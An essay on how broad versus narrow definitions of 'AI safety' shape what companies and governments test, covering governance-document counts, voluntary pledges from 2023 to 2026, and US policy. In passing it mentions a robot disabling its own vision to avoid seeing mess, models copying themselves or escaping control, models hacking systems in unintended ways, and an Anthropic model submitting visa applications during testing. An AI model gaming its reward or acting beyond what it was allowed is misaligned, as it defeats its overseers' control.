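# How the meaning of "AI safety" shapes what companies and governments test

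## What "AI safety" has meant, and who wants it broad or narrow

Nearly everyone who uses the term "AI safety" would agree that it means preventing harm from artificial intelligence systems, but they disagree about which harms count. A narrow definition covers a few severe dangers: mass-casualty weapons, major cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape human control. A broad definition covers most of the ways AI can hurt people, including biased decisions, leaks of private data, false information, and lost jobs. Both definitions now appear in laws, government orders, and the reports companies publish about their models.

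The difference matters in practice because companies and governments test AI models in the name of safety. Each evaluation (any systematic test of what a model can do or tends to do) takes money and expert time, so someone has to decide which harms to test for. Some people fear that if "safety" covers too many harms, each will be tested less thoroughly, including the worst ones. Others expect a broad definition to bring in more expertise and more things that testers can measure. The definition may also have little effect on what gets tested, if testers choose harms that are easy to measure and areas where a law backs the results.

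### From one small community to an umbrella term

The term "AI safety" took hold among people who worried about machines that did not yet exist. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, date the concern to the mid-2000s and to debates about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with abilities as broad as a person's. The problem was how to keep such a system controllable and acting in humanity's interest. Semafor's technology editor, Albergotti (2024), recalled in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* that researchers who studied biased algorithms or surveillance saw themselves as working in other fields.

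In June 2016, six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley tried to make the discussion of AI safety more concrete. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) wrote about accidents, by which they meant "unintended and harmful behavior" that comes from poor design. Their example was a robot that cleans offices. It might knock over a vase that stands in its quickest path. If its designers reward it for seeing no mess, it might disable its own vision. It cannot ask a person about every object it is about to throw away. It might experiment by using a wet mop on an electrical socket, and habits that work in an office could be dangerous on a factory floor. Olah (2016) announced the paper on Google's research blog in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, complaining that most earlier discussion had been hypothetical.

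"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" does not fully support either the broad or the narrow use of the term today. Amodei and colleagues strongly supported work on privacy, security, fairness and economics, but treated it as a different class of problem. They also noted that public discussion often used "AI safety" to mean accident risk. Their usage therefore excluded bias, but it was not limited to extinction. They thought that talk of superintelligent machines was unnecessary and tended to be imprecise, and they counted a robot breaking a vase as a safety failure.

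By 2016, people were already arguing over near-term and long-term dangers. In *Transcript*, a Future of Life Institute interview with Amodei, Conn (2016) described watching four White House symposia that summer at which researchers insisted on discussing only short-term issues. The older meaning persisted, and *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) still describes AI safety as a field about "long-term risks associated with the creation of AGI". By 2022 the meaning had begun to widen. A survey that year by Hendrycks and colleagues, cited in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), added monitoring and "systemic safety", meaning the safety of the setting around a model, with AI-assisted cyberattack as an example.

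After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, politicians needed a term for the risks of AI. A year later, in a speech timed to coincide with Britain's AI safety summit, Vice President Kamala Harris called for attention to "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity to threats to individuals and communities. In *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, Chen (2023) called this smart politics because it joined two groups that had been ignoring or insulting each other. By March 2024, Albergotti could list human extinction, algorithmic bias and the lack of diversity in AI-generated pictures among the issues people called "AI safety". The new US AI Safety Institute's mandate ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy to workforce skills.

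By 2024, two American documents promised safe AI but meant largely different things by it. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights called for independent audits and protection from discrimination in ordinary use. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, aimed to prevent mass casualties and very large financial damage. Wang (2024) observed in *Contesting AI Safety* that a model could satisfy either document's standard and fail the other's. Wang calls a term like "AI safety" a "boundary object", something that lets groups work together without agreeing on what it means. Speechwriters can use that ambiguity, but testers need to know which meaning applies.

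### Safety and security

"Security" also needs defining, because some governments have since replaced "safety" with it. Lin and colleagues distinguish the two terms by intent. Safety deals with unintended harm, such as a chatbot giving wrong medical advice because of gaps in its training data, and security deals with deliberate attack. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, instead distinguishes them by the direction of harm. Safety means preventing a system from harming the world around it, and security means preventing the world, especially attackers, from harming the system.

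Under both rules, a stolen model is a security problem and a loan model that quietly disfavours one group is a safety problem. The rules give different results for red-teaming, one of the most common AI tests, in which people or programs try to make a model misbehave, for instance by coaxing it into explaining how to make a weapon. Lin and colleagues would class a successful attempt as a security problem because there is an attacker. Khlaaf classes it as a safety problem because the harm runs outward from the model, and adds that cybersecurity people use "red-teaming" to mean a staged attack that tests whether an organisation notices and responds.

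So a government can relabel its weapons tests from "safety" to "security" without rewriting any of them. Britain's institute made the same change to its name, while Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both. Tests of the loan model can't be relabeled this way, because nobody is attacking it. Switching from safety to security therefore keeps misuse in scope but drops accidental harm, at least on paper.

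### What governance documents mention

The MIT AI Risk Initiative used a language model to rate about 1,000 documents against a list of 24 kinds of risk, to see which harms governments write about. The documents came from AGORA, a collection of laws, regulations, standards and similar documents on AI kept by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The most widely covered risks were security weaknesses in AI systems, governance failure, lack of capability or robustness, loss of privacy, and lack of transparency. The least covered were the welfare of AI systems themselves, risks from many AI agents interacting, "economic and cultural devaluation of human effort", concentration of power, and environmental harm.

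*The AI risk repository* (2024) lists "devaluation of human effort" among its five least covered risks, but that category is mostly about generative AI trained on other people's writing and art, and about culture growing more uniform. Employment is in a separate category, "increased inequality and decline in employment quality", so the low coverage of devaluation doesn't mean that employment is among the five. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, describes the employment category as including automating jobs, making them worse, and leaving workers in exploitative dependence on employers.

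*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives exact counts for 684 US federal documents with activity between January 2020 and January 2026. It distinguishes a brief mention from "good coverage", which requires specific measures and usually runs to a paragraph or more.

| Kind of risk | Documents that mention it | Of those, documents with detailed measures |
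|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Inequality and employment quality | 36 | 7 |
| Economic and cultural devaluation | 16 | 0 |

In this federal subset, employment does fall into the bottom five, with 36 documents, or about 5%. AI pursuing its own goals, the fear from which the field grew, ranks just above it, with 38. The harm that narrow definitions are meant to keep in focus is therefore about as rare in these documents as the harm that broad definitions most often add, and system security appears far more often than either.

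These numbers have limitations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified the documents, and CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* says that the team chose it after comparing five language models with six human reviewers on only six documents. The MIT group warns that the model tends to record coverage wherever governance language appears. An earlier version, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, told readers to disregard the high rank of "governance failure" for this reason. AGORA leaves out general laws that never mention AI, so most labour and discrimination law is missing, and it counts a bill that was never enacted as much as an enacted statute. The counts also cover documents about AI whether or not they use the word "safety", so they show where official attention goes, which is closely related to what "safety" means but not the same.

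### Five steps from a definition to a test

Legislators can easily mention a harm without regulating it. Hung and colleagues raise the possibility of "symbolic governance", in which a document acknowledges a risk but contains nothing enforceable about it, though they add that short passages alone are not proof of this. Turning a mention into an enforceable test takes five steps: listing the risk, naming a test for it, setting a pass mark, attaching a consequence to failing, and letting an outsider check.

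For example, Khlaaf gives a rule for self-driving cars changing lanes. The car must not cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. The listed risk is a collision, and 2 metres per second squared is the pass mark. A regulator could then test the car in a few hundred merges on a track among cars fitted with instruments, have a public inspector read the instruments, and keep the car off the market if it breaks the rule.

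The test is weaker if any of these steps is missing. Without a pass mark, the manufacturer can measure 3.1 and describe the result as encouraging. If there is a pass mark but no consequence for failing, it can measure 3.1 and still sell the car. Without an inspector, it may well report 1.9 instead of 3.1.

AI governance seems to stop early in this sequence most of the time. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026) scored 21 laws, standards and company policies against 29 kinds of risk, from 0 for no mention to 3 for provisions with enforcement. The average was 0.64, and economic and societal risks scored close to 0. Only 2% of the scores were 3, almost all of them in two European Union laws. One person did the scoring, so the exact figures are not very reliable, but a gap that large would remain even if others disagreed with many of the individual scores.

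### The case for separate names

The best-known statement of the narrow case is in Albergotti's article. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about AI for more than a decade, objected to using the same label for keeping AI from killing everyone and for getting banks' AI to lend fairly. "AI extinction risk and AI bias risk are different risks", he said, and different problems call for different thinking. Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, made the point more mildly, saying that people should "just be more precise about the concerns that you have" and, if they are worried about deepfakes, say so.

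Different AI risks plainly need different tests. To test a lending model, an examiner compares approval rates and errors across groups of applicants. To test whether a model could help build a biological weapon, an examiner needs biologists, and probably a comparison between novices who have the model and novices who don't. Almost nothing from one test can be reused in the other. But both can be called "AI safety" without being confused, just as a hospital can run both blood tests and X-rays. The shared name does damage only if it leads to a shared budget, staff or score.

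Albergotti draws an analogy with the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which protects workers from physical harm. He asks readers to imagine that OSHA also had to prevent discrimination, retrain people after layoffs, check that products were safe and cut carbon emissions. No agency, he argues, has the capacity for all that. This argument about priorities has some force, since people who can judge a model's knowledge of virology are scarce. But OSHA can be narrow because other agencies, with their own statutes, handle discrimination and pollution. If an AI safety institute leaves bias out of its work, another body likewise has to handle it.

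The other fear in the article is political. The White House's advisory committee on AI had just held a panel on what counts as AI safety, and one attendee worried that grouping content moderation with bioweapons would make the whole subject look like "woke AI" to conservatives. Google's Gemini had recently produced pictures of America's founders as Black men, and the venture capitalist Mike Solana was mocking the idea that this and human extinction were one topic. Yudkowsky guessed that people in the field of AI bias were deliberately broadening the word "safety" to stop work on extinction. He offered no evidence for that motive, but the prediction that contested topics would discredit uncontested ones doesn't depend on it.

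That prediction concerns political support, and it could be wrong. A government that dislikes bias testing might cut all safety testing, as the attendee feared. Or it might cut only the bias testing, in which case being grouped with it never endangered the bioweapons tests.

### The case for one field

Alondra Nelson, who led work on the AI Bill of Rights, gave Albergotti the opposite history. In her account, academics and companies' trust-and-safety teams had first defined the problem broadly, and Britain's new institute then tried to narrow it to technical questions about future systems. The 2016 paper is evidence against her on the phrase "AI safety" itself, since Amodei and colleagues put fairness and privacy outside it. She has a better case on the work, because trust-and-safety teams were dealing with harassment and fraud under the name of safety well before language models arrived.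 She also answered the political worry, saying that efforts to address teenagers' mental health, fraud against the elderly and surveillance of workers all have some support in both American parties.

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) ask which concept of AI safety it would be best to have, a question that isn't settled by who used the term first. They argue that a research project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, regardless of the size of the harm or the method used.

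They want a definition of AI safety to explain what typical research in the field has in common and to help reduce harm. They argue that a definition based on catastrophe explains the research badly, because so much of it (making models robust, working out what goes on inside them, training them on human preferences) studies present systems and applies to almost any harm. For example, a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both were in its training text. On reducing harm, they compare three imaginary research communities. One chooses projects and expert advisers purely by how much harm they can help prevent, another considers only future catastrophes, and a third accepts only engineering methods. The first community can do anything the other two can, and more, so it should prevent more harm.

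Harding and Kirk-Giannini address the objection that a broad definition of AI safety would dilute attention to catastrophic risks. They argue that these risks would lose only their automatic priority, and that work on them would still come first if it had the most merit. But they suspect it won't come first, and for anyone who shares Yudkowsky's view of the stakes, that is the problem with a broad definition.

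Their comparison has a further problem, which matters more for testing. It is almost true by definition if people can judge merit, but they themselves point out that technical work on existing systems is much easier to do and to assess. A community that honestly ranked projects by demonstrated merit would therefore favour work on harms it could already measure, whatever their size. It would neglect the worst cases without anyone deciding to, because progress on them would be hard to show.

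They recommend that both kinds of research share conferences and journals, that AI companies not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that experts on social harms take part when politicians discuss safety. They don't prescribe any particular test. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, comes closer to test design. She argues that a broad agenda lets legislators target specific, observable failures and gives companies measurable standards to meet, while a narrow one invites speculative pledges about doomsday. She adds that a broad agenda should make coalitions easier to form, because security specialists and safety engineers would see their own work in it.

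Her evidence is a review she wrote with Balint Gyevnar of 383 peer-reviewed papers published up to November 2023. Very few dealt explicitly with extinction, and about two-thirds proposed or tested a concrete fix. This shows that a large, practical literature already exists on AI safety in the broad sense. The review is less representative of the catastrophic-risk community, which publishes much of its work on web forums and in company reports that a search of peer-reviewed papers would miss.

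Some people who care about social harms do not want them counted as AI safety. Chen, policy director of the research institute Data & Society, expects the broad definition to produce tests, and dislikes the prospect. He cites the Truman administration's "right to safety", which he says turned a campaign against racist violence into a programme for modernising the police. In the same way, people who object to AI as a system for extracting data and weakening workers could be left with nothing to ask for except another audit. Harding and Kirk-Giannini partly concede this. They accept that questions of power and legitimacy do not fit naturally into the language of harm reduction, and so fall outside even their definition.

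### The safety engineers' objection

Engineers who certify aircraft and reactors criticize both camps. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) starts from an international standard's definition of safety, "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". To apply it, an engineer needs to know what the system is, where it will run and how much risk people will tolerate there. Aviation authorities, for example, approve a particular design for particular conditions. No test exists for the safety of vehicles in general, and on this view no test can establish the "general" safety of a model used both to write poems and to select military targets.

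Industrial standards use Safety Integrity Levels to set a numerical pass mark for how often a protective function may fail when it is needed. The range is between 1 time in 10 and 1 in 100 at level 1, and between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 at level 4. Khlaaf and Myers West contrast this with the claims AI companies propose to defend, such as a model not causing "large-scale catastrophe", which have no number attached and no definition of catastrophe. They also care about who picks the number. Chauncey Starr, who founded much of modern risk analysis, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. But he held that in a democracy experts should only measure the risk, and the public and its representatives should decide how much of it to accept. An AI company that writes its own threshold both measures the risk and decides how much is acceptable.

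The engineers count a broad range of harms as safety problems but are strict about method. Khlaaf's worked example of a hazard is a language model whose output encodes bias against some groups. She rates its severity as critical and its likelihood as somewhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. Their method rules out a long checklist of harms as firmly as a set of abstract puzzles about dangerous capabilities.

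Khlaaf's remedy is a separate risk assessment for each intended use. That would serve a hospital buying a diagnostic tool very well, but it leaves a developer with no test at the moment of release, when one model becomes available for thousands of uses, most of them still unknown. Some harms also depend very little on the setting. Working instructions for growing a pathogen are about as dangerous from a homework helper as from a laboratory assistant. And Khlaaf grants that nobody yet knows how to estimate failure rates for machine-learning systems the way engineers do for control equipment, so the number she wants does not exist for most AI harms, severe or mundane. Her co-authored paper dismisses many feared capabilities as speculative, but that is a separate claim, and her point about pass marks stands without it.

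This argument is the one in the dispute most directly about how to design tests. Yudkowsky, Nelson, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue mainly about what to work on and whom to listen to, and much of the Semafor quarrel is about who will keep political support.

### What each side expects of the tests

If the dilution argument is right, governments and companies that define AI safety broadly should run fewer or shallower tests for weapons, cyberattack and loss of control than those that define it narrowly. Narrowing the definition should lead to more expert hours on those tests and firmer pass marks. If an institute dropped bias and privacy from its remit and its weapons testing did not change, that would be evidence against the argument.

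Supporters of the broad definition should expect tests for bias, privacy and fraud to appear where official documents call these things safety, and to be rare elsewhere. They should also expect methods developed for one risk to help with others, so that a technique for catching hate speech also helps to catch weapons advice. Harding and Kirk-Giannini warn that a narrow definition lets developers talk about safety while they resist effective regulation. Chen would also expect the new tests, and would look at what did not happen alongside them.

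Khlaaf and Myers West would predict that general-purpose models will be given scores but no meaningful pass marks, however "AI safety" is defined. They would expect real limits only where a rule names a product and a use, as the lane-change rule does.

If measurement and enforcement matter more than the definition, a single long list should contain some harms with serious tests and others with none. The federal documents already show some of this pattern. Of those that mention discrimination, which American law has prohibited for decades, 43% set out detailed measures, compared with 19% for inequality and employment. Employment is the hardest case for the view that listing a harm gets it tested, because it is not obvious what a tester could ask a model to find out how many people it will put out of work.

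## Voluntary commitments, from the 2023 White House list to the 2026 accord

Since 2023, AI companies have signed three prominent safety pledges, two at the White House and one at an international summit in Seoul. None was backed by law, so they are a fairly good way to see the effect of a list of harms by itself. The 2023 list is broad and the two later ones are narrow.

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House, 2026 |
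|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16 | 16 at the summit | 6 |
| Harms in scope | Weapons, cyberattack, loss of control, bias, privacy, harm to children | "Severe" risks, which each company picks | Cyber, biological and chemical threats, misaligned models, unintended hacking |
| Main check | Red-teaming inside and outside the company | Risk assessment through a model's life | Monitoring in training and use, plus an outside audit |
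| Pass mark | None | Thresholds that each company sets | Internal standards that each company sets by 31 January 2027 |
| Consequence of failing | None | A promise not to build or release the model | None announced |

### The broad list of 2023

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Under safety, the companies promised to red-team their models and share information about dangers. Under security, they promised to protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run) and to reward outsiders who report flaws. The other four commitments, under trust, were to help people recognise AI-generated audio and images, report what their models can and cannot do, research risks to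 society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change, which also included training for students and workers.

The red-teaming promise was the most directly relevant to testing. It covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, cyber capabilities, control of autonomous systems, societal risks such as bias, and national security more generally. It thus combined the two subjects that Yudkowsky wanted to keep apart. But the White House did not specify how much red-teaming was enough or which results should cause concern.

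The White House list covered many harms, but the July 2023 version applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and every other model already released. A company that stayed behind its rivals had therefore promised almost nothing. In September, the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the signatory's own best model.

### What the companies could show

The best evidence on whether companies kept these promises comes from Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each. A company got the point only if its own public documents showed that it had done what it promised. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and anything published after 31 December 2024.

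Two of the researchers scored all 480 items separately and agreed on 363 (76%). The whole team then settled the rest. This agreement is not very high for yes-or-no questions, since random answers would match about half the time. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording in the commitments.

The average score was 52%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, averaged 74%, while the other companies averaged 39%. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 42.5%. Both groups had at least 15 months to act, and the researchers suspect that the promises suited the first group's existing business better. If so, part of the score reflects what companies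 would have done without a pledge.

| Commitment | Result across the 16 companies |
|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 2 companies showed tests in every listed risk area |
| Sharing information about risks | Average of about 48% over four indicators |
| Securing model weights | Average 17%; 11 companies at zero |
| Rewarding outsiders who find flaws | Average 34%; 8 companies at zero |
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | Average 92%; 14 companies at 100% |
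| Public reporting | All 16 reported capabilities; 15 reported inappropriate uses |
| Research on societal risks, privacy and children | 2 companies showed that they had empowered their trust-and-safety teams |
| AI for society's greatest challenges | No company met the indicator on helping citizens understand AI |

Only about five of the 30 indicators concern testing a model, with three on red-teaming and two on publishing test results. Bias appears in the red-teaming promise, but privacy and children appear mainly in a promise to "advance" privacy and "protect" children. The 2023 pledge lists these two risks without naming a test for either. Wang and colleagues had to decide what would satisfy such words, and they gave credit for fairly small steps. Meta got the point on children for its partnerships with two child-protection organisations, Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited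 Children, even though end-to-end encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

### Breadth, precision and secrecy

The result on red-teaming coverage is the most relevant to the dilution argument. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they had tested for every harm on the list. This doesn't show that the other 14 companies spread their testing too thin, because the indicator is all or nothing. A company that tested thoroughly for weapons and cyberattack but skipped bias would get the same zero as a company that tested for nothing, and each harm added to the list makes the point harder to get.

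The comparison between companies gives the dilution argument little support. OpenAI and Anthropic, which covered the most harms, tied with Microsoft for the top score on securing model weights, at 67%. They were also the only two companies to get credit for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute examine their models. So the companies that tested most widely were also doing the most on severe risks. Money and staff probably explain both, so the pattern doesn't show that broad testing helps. But it does suggest that broad testing wasn't what kept the other companies from doing more on severe risks.

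Wang and colleagues complain that the commitments are often vaguely worded and that none states what would count as keeping it. They recommend that future commitments name a specific goal and the evidence that would prove it was met. Yet companies scored worst on securing model weights, one of the most specific commitments in the document. It required them to adopt cybersecurity practices for the weights, run a programme to detect insider threats, and limit access to staff who needed it. Eleven companies had no public evidence of any of the three.

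Some of those companies may guard their weights well and prefer not to describe how. The researchers accept that full openness about security could weaken it, but they point out that each indicator was met publicly by at least one company, so some disclosure must be possible. Another possible explanation for the low average is that the promise made little sense for several signatories, which mostly didn't develop models. The scoring was inconsistent in such cases. Companies that made no audio or image models got full marks for labelling them, while companies with few or no weights to protect got zero for not protecting them. This probably makes the gap between 92% and 17% look larger than it should. Among the seven companies that did make audio or image models, the labelling score was still 84%.

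Secrecy doesn't explain the 34% result for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Companies had good reason to publicise these rewards, which work only if outsiders hear about them. Half the companies had nothing that counted towards this commitment. Salesforce, for example, claimed credit for its existing bug-bounty programme but hadn't specified that the programme covered its AI systems. Most companies didn't fully keep this promise even though it was concrete, so precise wording doesn't seem to be enough to make companies follow through.

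The promises companies kept tended to be ones that a commercial motive or an existing institution already encouraged. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which they also do to sell the models. Several used Content Credentials, an industry standard for recording where an image came from. All 16 got a point for joining a forum on AI risks because the government had already set up the US AI Safety Consortium.

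The researchers also complain that nobody monitored the pledge. They suggest, for instance, that companies report after six months on what they did about each commitment. That seems sensible, but the scores can't show how much it would help, since the White House created no monitoring for any of the eight commitments. There is also no baseline from before July 2023. The 52% average measures what companies could document, which may be well above or below the effect of signing.

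### Seoul: severe risks and a deadline

Governments tried a narrower design at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included nine of the White House group and newcomers such as Mistral AI in France, Naver and Samsung in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu in China. The text opened by repeating much of the 2023 list as good practice, including research on societal risks, but its new obligations covered only severe risks.

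Each company promised to assess its models for such risks and to set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable unless reduced. If a company couldn't bring a model's risks below those thresholds, it would not develop or release the model. This was a large step beyond the 2023 pledge, which had no pass mark. But the companies also chose which risks counted as severe and where to set each threshold, choices Starr would have left to the public.

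The Seoul text also required companies to publish their policies by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies in March 2025. Ten had signed in Seoul: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The other two were Magic and Nvidia. So six of the original 16 signatories missed the deadline (IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu), and xAI met it only with a draft.

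Ten out of 16 is a mediocre record for a promise to publish a document, but anyone can check it without researchers first having to invent 30 indicators. It is harder to tell whether the policies contain thresholds that would ever stop a release, and the answer depends on what each company wrote.

The narrow definition may have helped here. Negotiators could ask for a limit on intolerable risk because everyone could imagine a risk that deserved one, whereas a threshold for "advancing privacy" is hard to phrase. But a broad pledge could just as easily have included the date and the named document, which were the parts that showed whether signatories had complied.

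### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* names the signatories: Sundar Pichai of Alphabet, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Elon Musk for the company that includes xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the 2023 White House commitments and those made in Seoul, did not sign. The same day, Trump published the document under the title "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's name for AI in general.

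The accord has four points:

1. Companies will monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model does what its developers intend) during training and use, in areas "like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". They will also ensure that models don't hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. They will empower an internal team to check that these controls work.
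3. They will bring in outside evaluators.
4. An independent committee of the board will review reports on the controls.

The named areas do not include bias, privacy, children or jobs. Nuclear and radiological threats are also missing, though the word "like" leaves room for them. Unintended hacking is a more specific harm than anything in the 2023 red-teaming list. It is probably there because of recent events, since a risk list written after an incident tends to include that incident, whatever definition of safety the list uses. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* traces the latest push for safety to a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI now faces a class-action lawsuit over the hack.

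The second point follows a 2023 promise by companies to empower their trust-and-safety teams. Wang and colleagues looked for a named team with either adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks, and found one only at Google and Inflection. Five of the six companies in the 2026 accord had also signed in 2023. For four of those five (Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI), there was no public evidence by the end of 2024 that they had kept the earlier promise.

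The accord carries no penalties. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would be "policing each other". An executive order from June took the same approach. *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (Tech Times, 2026) explains that agencies could get early access to models under that order but could not block them. Zuckerberg told reporters the accord was a start. Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the risks. Trump also said that outsiders would struggle to get into models this complex, although the accord relies on outside auditors.

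### Auditors before standards

The accord had no dates at first. An AI task force that the government calls the Super Intelligence Force took it up in October, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman quoted in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force told companies to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes this warning but mentions no specific penalty.

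On 15 October the task force adopted its charter, which started a 120-day window, closing in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. The task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and dual-use applications; and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). These areas are close to the harms in the accord and are no broader.

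The deadlines were announced on 3 December 2026. By the end of that month, each of the six companies must form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a board committee meeting. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

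An audit compares what a company does with a stated rule, but companies must hire their auditors a month before the rule has to exist, and each company will write its own. Even if an auditor confirmed that a company followed its standards perfectly, the public would still not know whether the standards were any good. Khlaaf and Myers West make this complaint about self-written thresholds, and adding an auditor doesn't answer it. It would be more useful for the auditors or the task force to help set the standard first.

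Even so, the deadlines improve on 2023 in one respect. A company either has or hasn't hired an auditor by 31 December, though it may not disclose which. The accord defines harms at least as narrowly as the Seoul commitments do, but it still falls short of them on the point that matters most for testing, because companies have not promised to name a level of risk at which they would stop. Negotiators asked for such a threshold in Seoul but not in Washington, so a narrow definition of harm evidently doesn't produce one by itself.

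The companies don't seem committed to either definition. In early December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, all signatories of the accord, also signed the ten Dumfries House Principles for a "human-centred approach" to AI, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, credits the drafting to the Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit focused on British-American relations. The four companies thus signed a narrow American pledge and a wider British one within ten weeks, which was easy because neither obliged them to run a particular test.

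## The United States: from a broad safety order to a classified cyber test

In October 2023, President Biden gave the US government one of the broadest official definitions of AI safety. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a test for a single danger, the use of AI models for hacking. Testing changed less than the definition did, because even under the broad definition the government's published tests of leading models covered only a few severe risks.

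### Many harms, few duties to test

Biden's Executive Order 14110, on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, covered biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI-generated fakes, discrimination in housing and criminal justice, patient safety, privacy, competition and the treatment of workers. Most of its instructions required federal agencies to write guidance or reports, and very few required anyone to test a model.

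According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the order regulated companies in only two main ways. Cloud providers had to report foreign customers who trained powerful models. AI developers had to report on their own training runs, how they protected their model weights, and the results of their red-teaming. This second requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, more than any developer was known to have used at the time.

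Even that rule required developers only to report tests, not to run them. Until the government published guidelines on red-teaming, developers had to report any results they had on biological weapons, software flaws and ways to exploit them, attempts to influence events, and models that copy themselves. A company that hadn't tested for one of these had nothing to report on it, and even a bad result would not have delayed a release. Although the order was very broad, its only binding requirement on developers about testing covered a narrow list of harms that left out bias and privacy.

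The legal basis probably contributed to this. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence, and weapons fit under such a law more easily than unfair lending does. Even so, the free-market group Americans for Prosperity thought he had applied it too broadly. Its foundation sued for records on why he had invoked emergency powers, as it announced in *AFP Foundation Files Lawsuit Over President Biden's AI Overreach* (2024).

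The strictest rule on bias applied to the government's own use of AI. Under guidance that the White House budget office issued in March 2024, an agency that used AI in decisions about people's rights had to check whether the system treated demographic groups differently, and correct any discrimination it found. An agency that couldn't comply by 1 December 2024 had to stop using the system unless it got an extension or a waiver. This is close to what Khlaaf recommends, a test of one system in one use, with a consequence for noncompliance. The rule did not apply to the general-purpose models that companies released to the public.

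### What the AI Safety Institute tested

Biden's Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute* puts its first budget at $10 million. That is very little for a mandate that ranged from nuclear weapons to workforce skills, so people worried about dilution had good reason to watch how the institute spent it.

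In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements didn't provide for public transparency about the tests and didn't include every frontier developer. The institute did publish two sets of results in 2024, both from joint work with its British counterpart.

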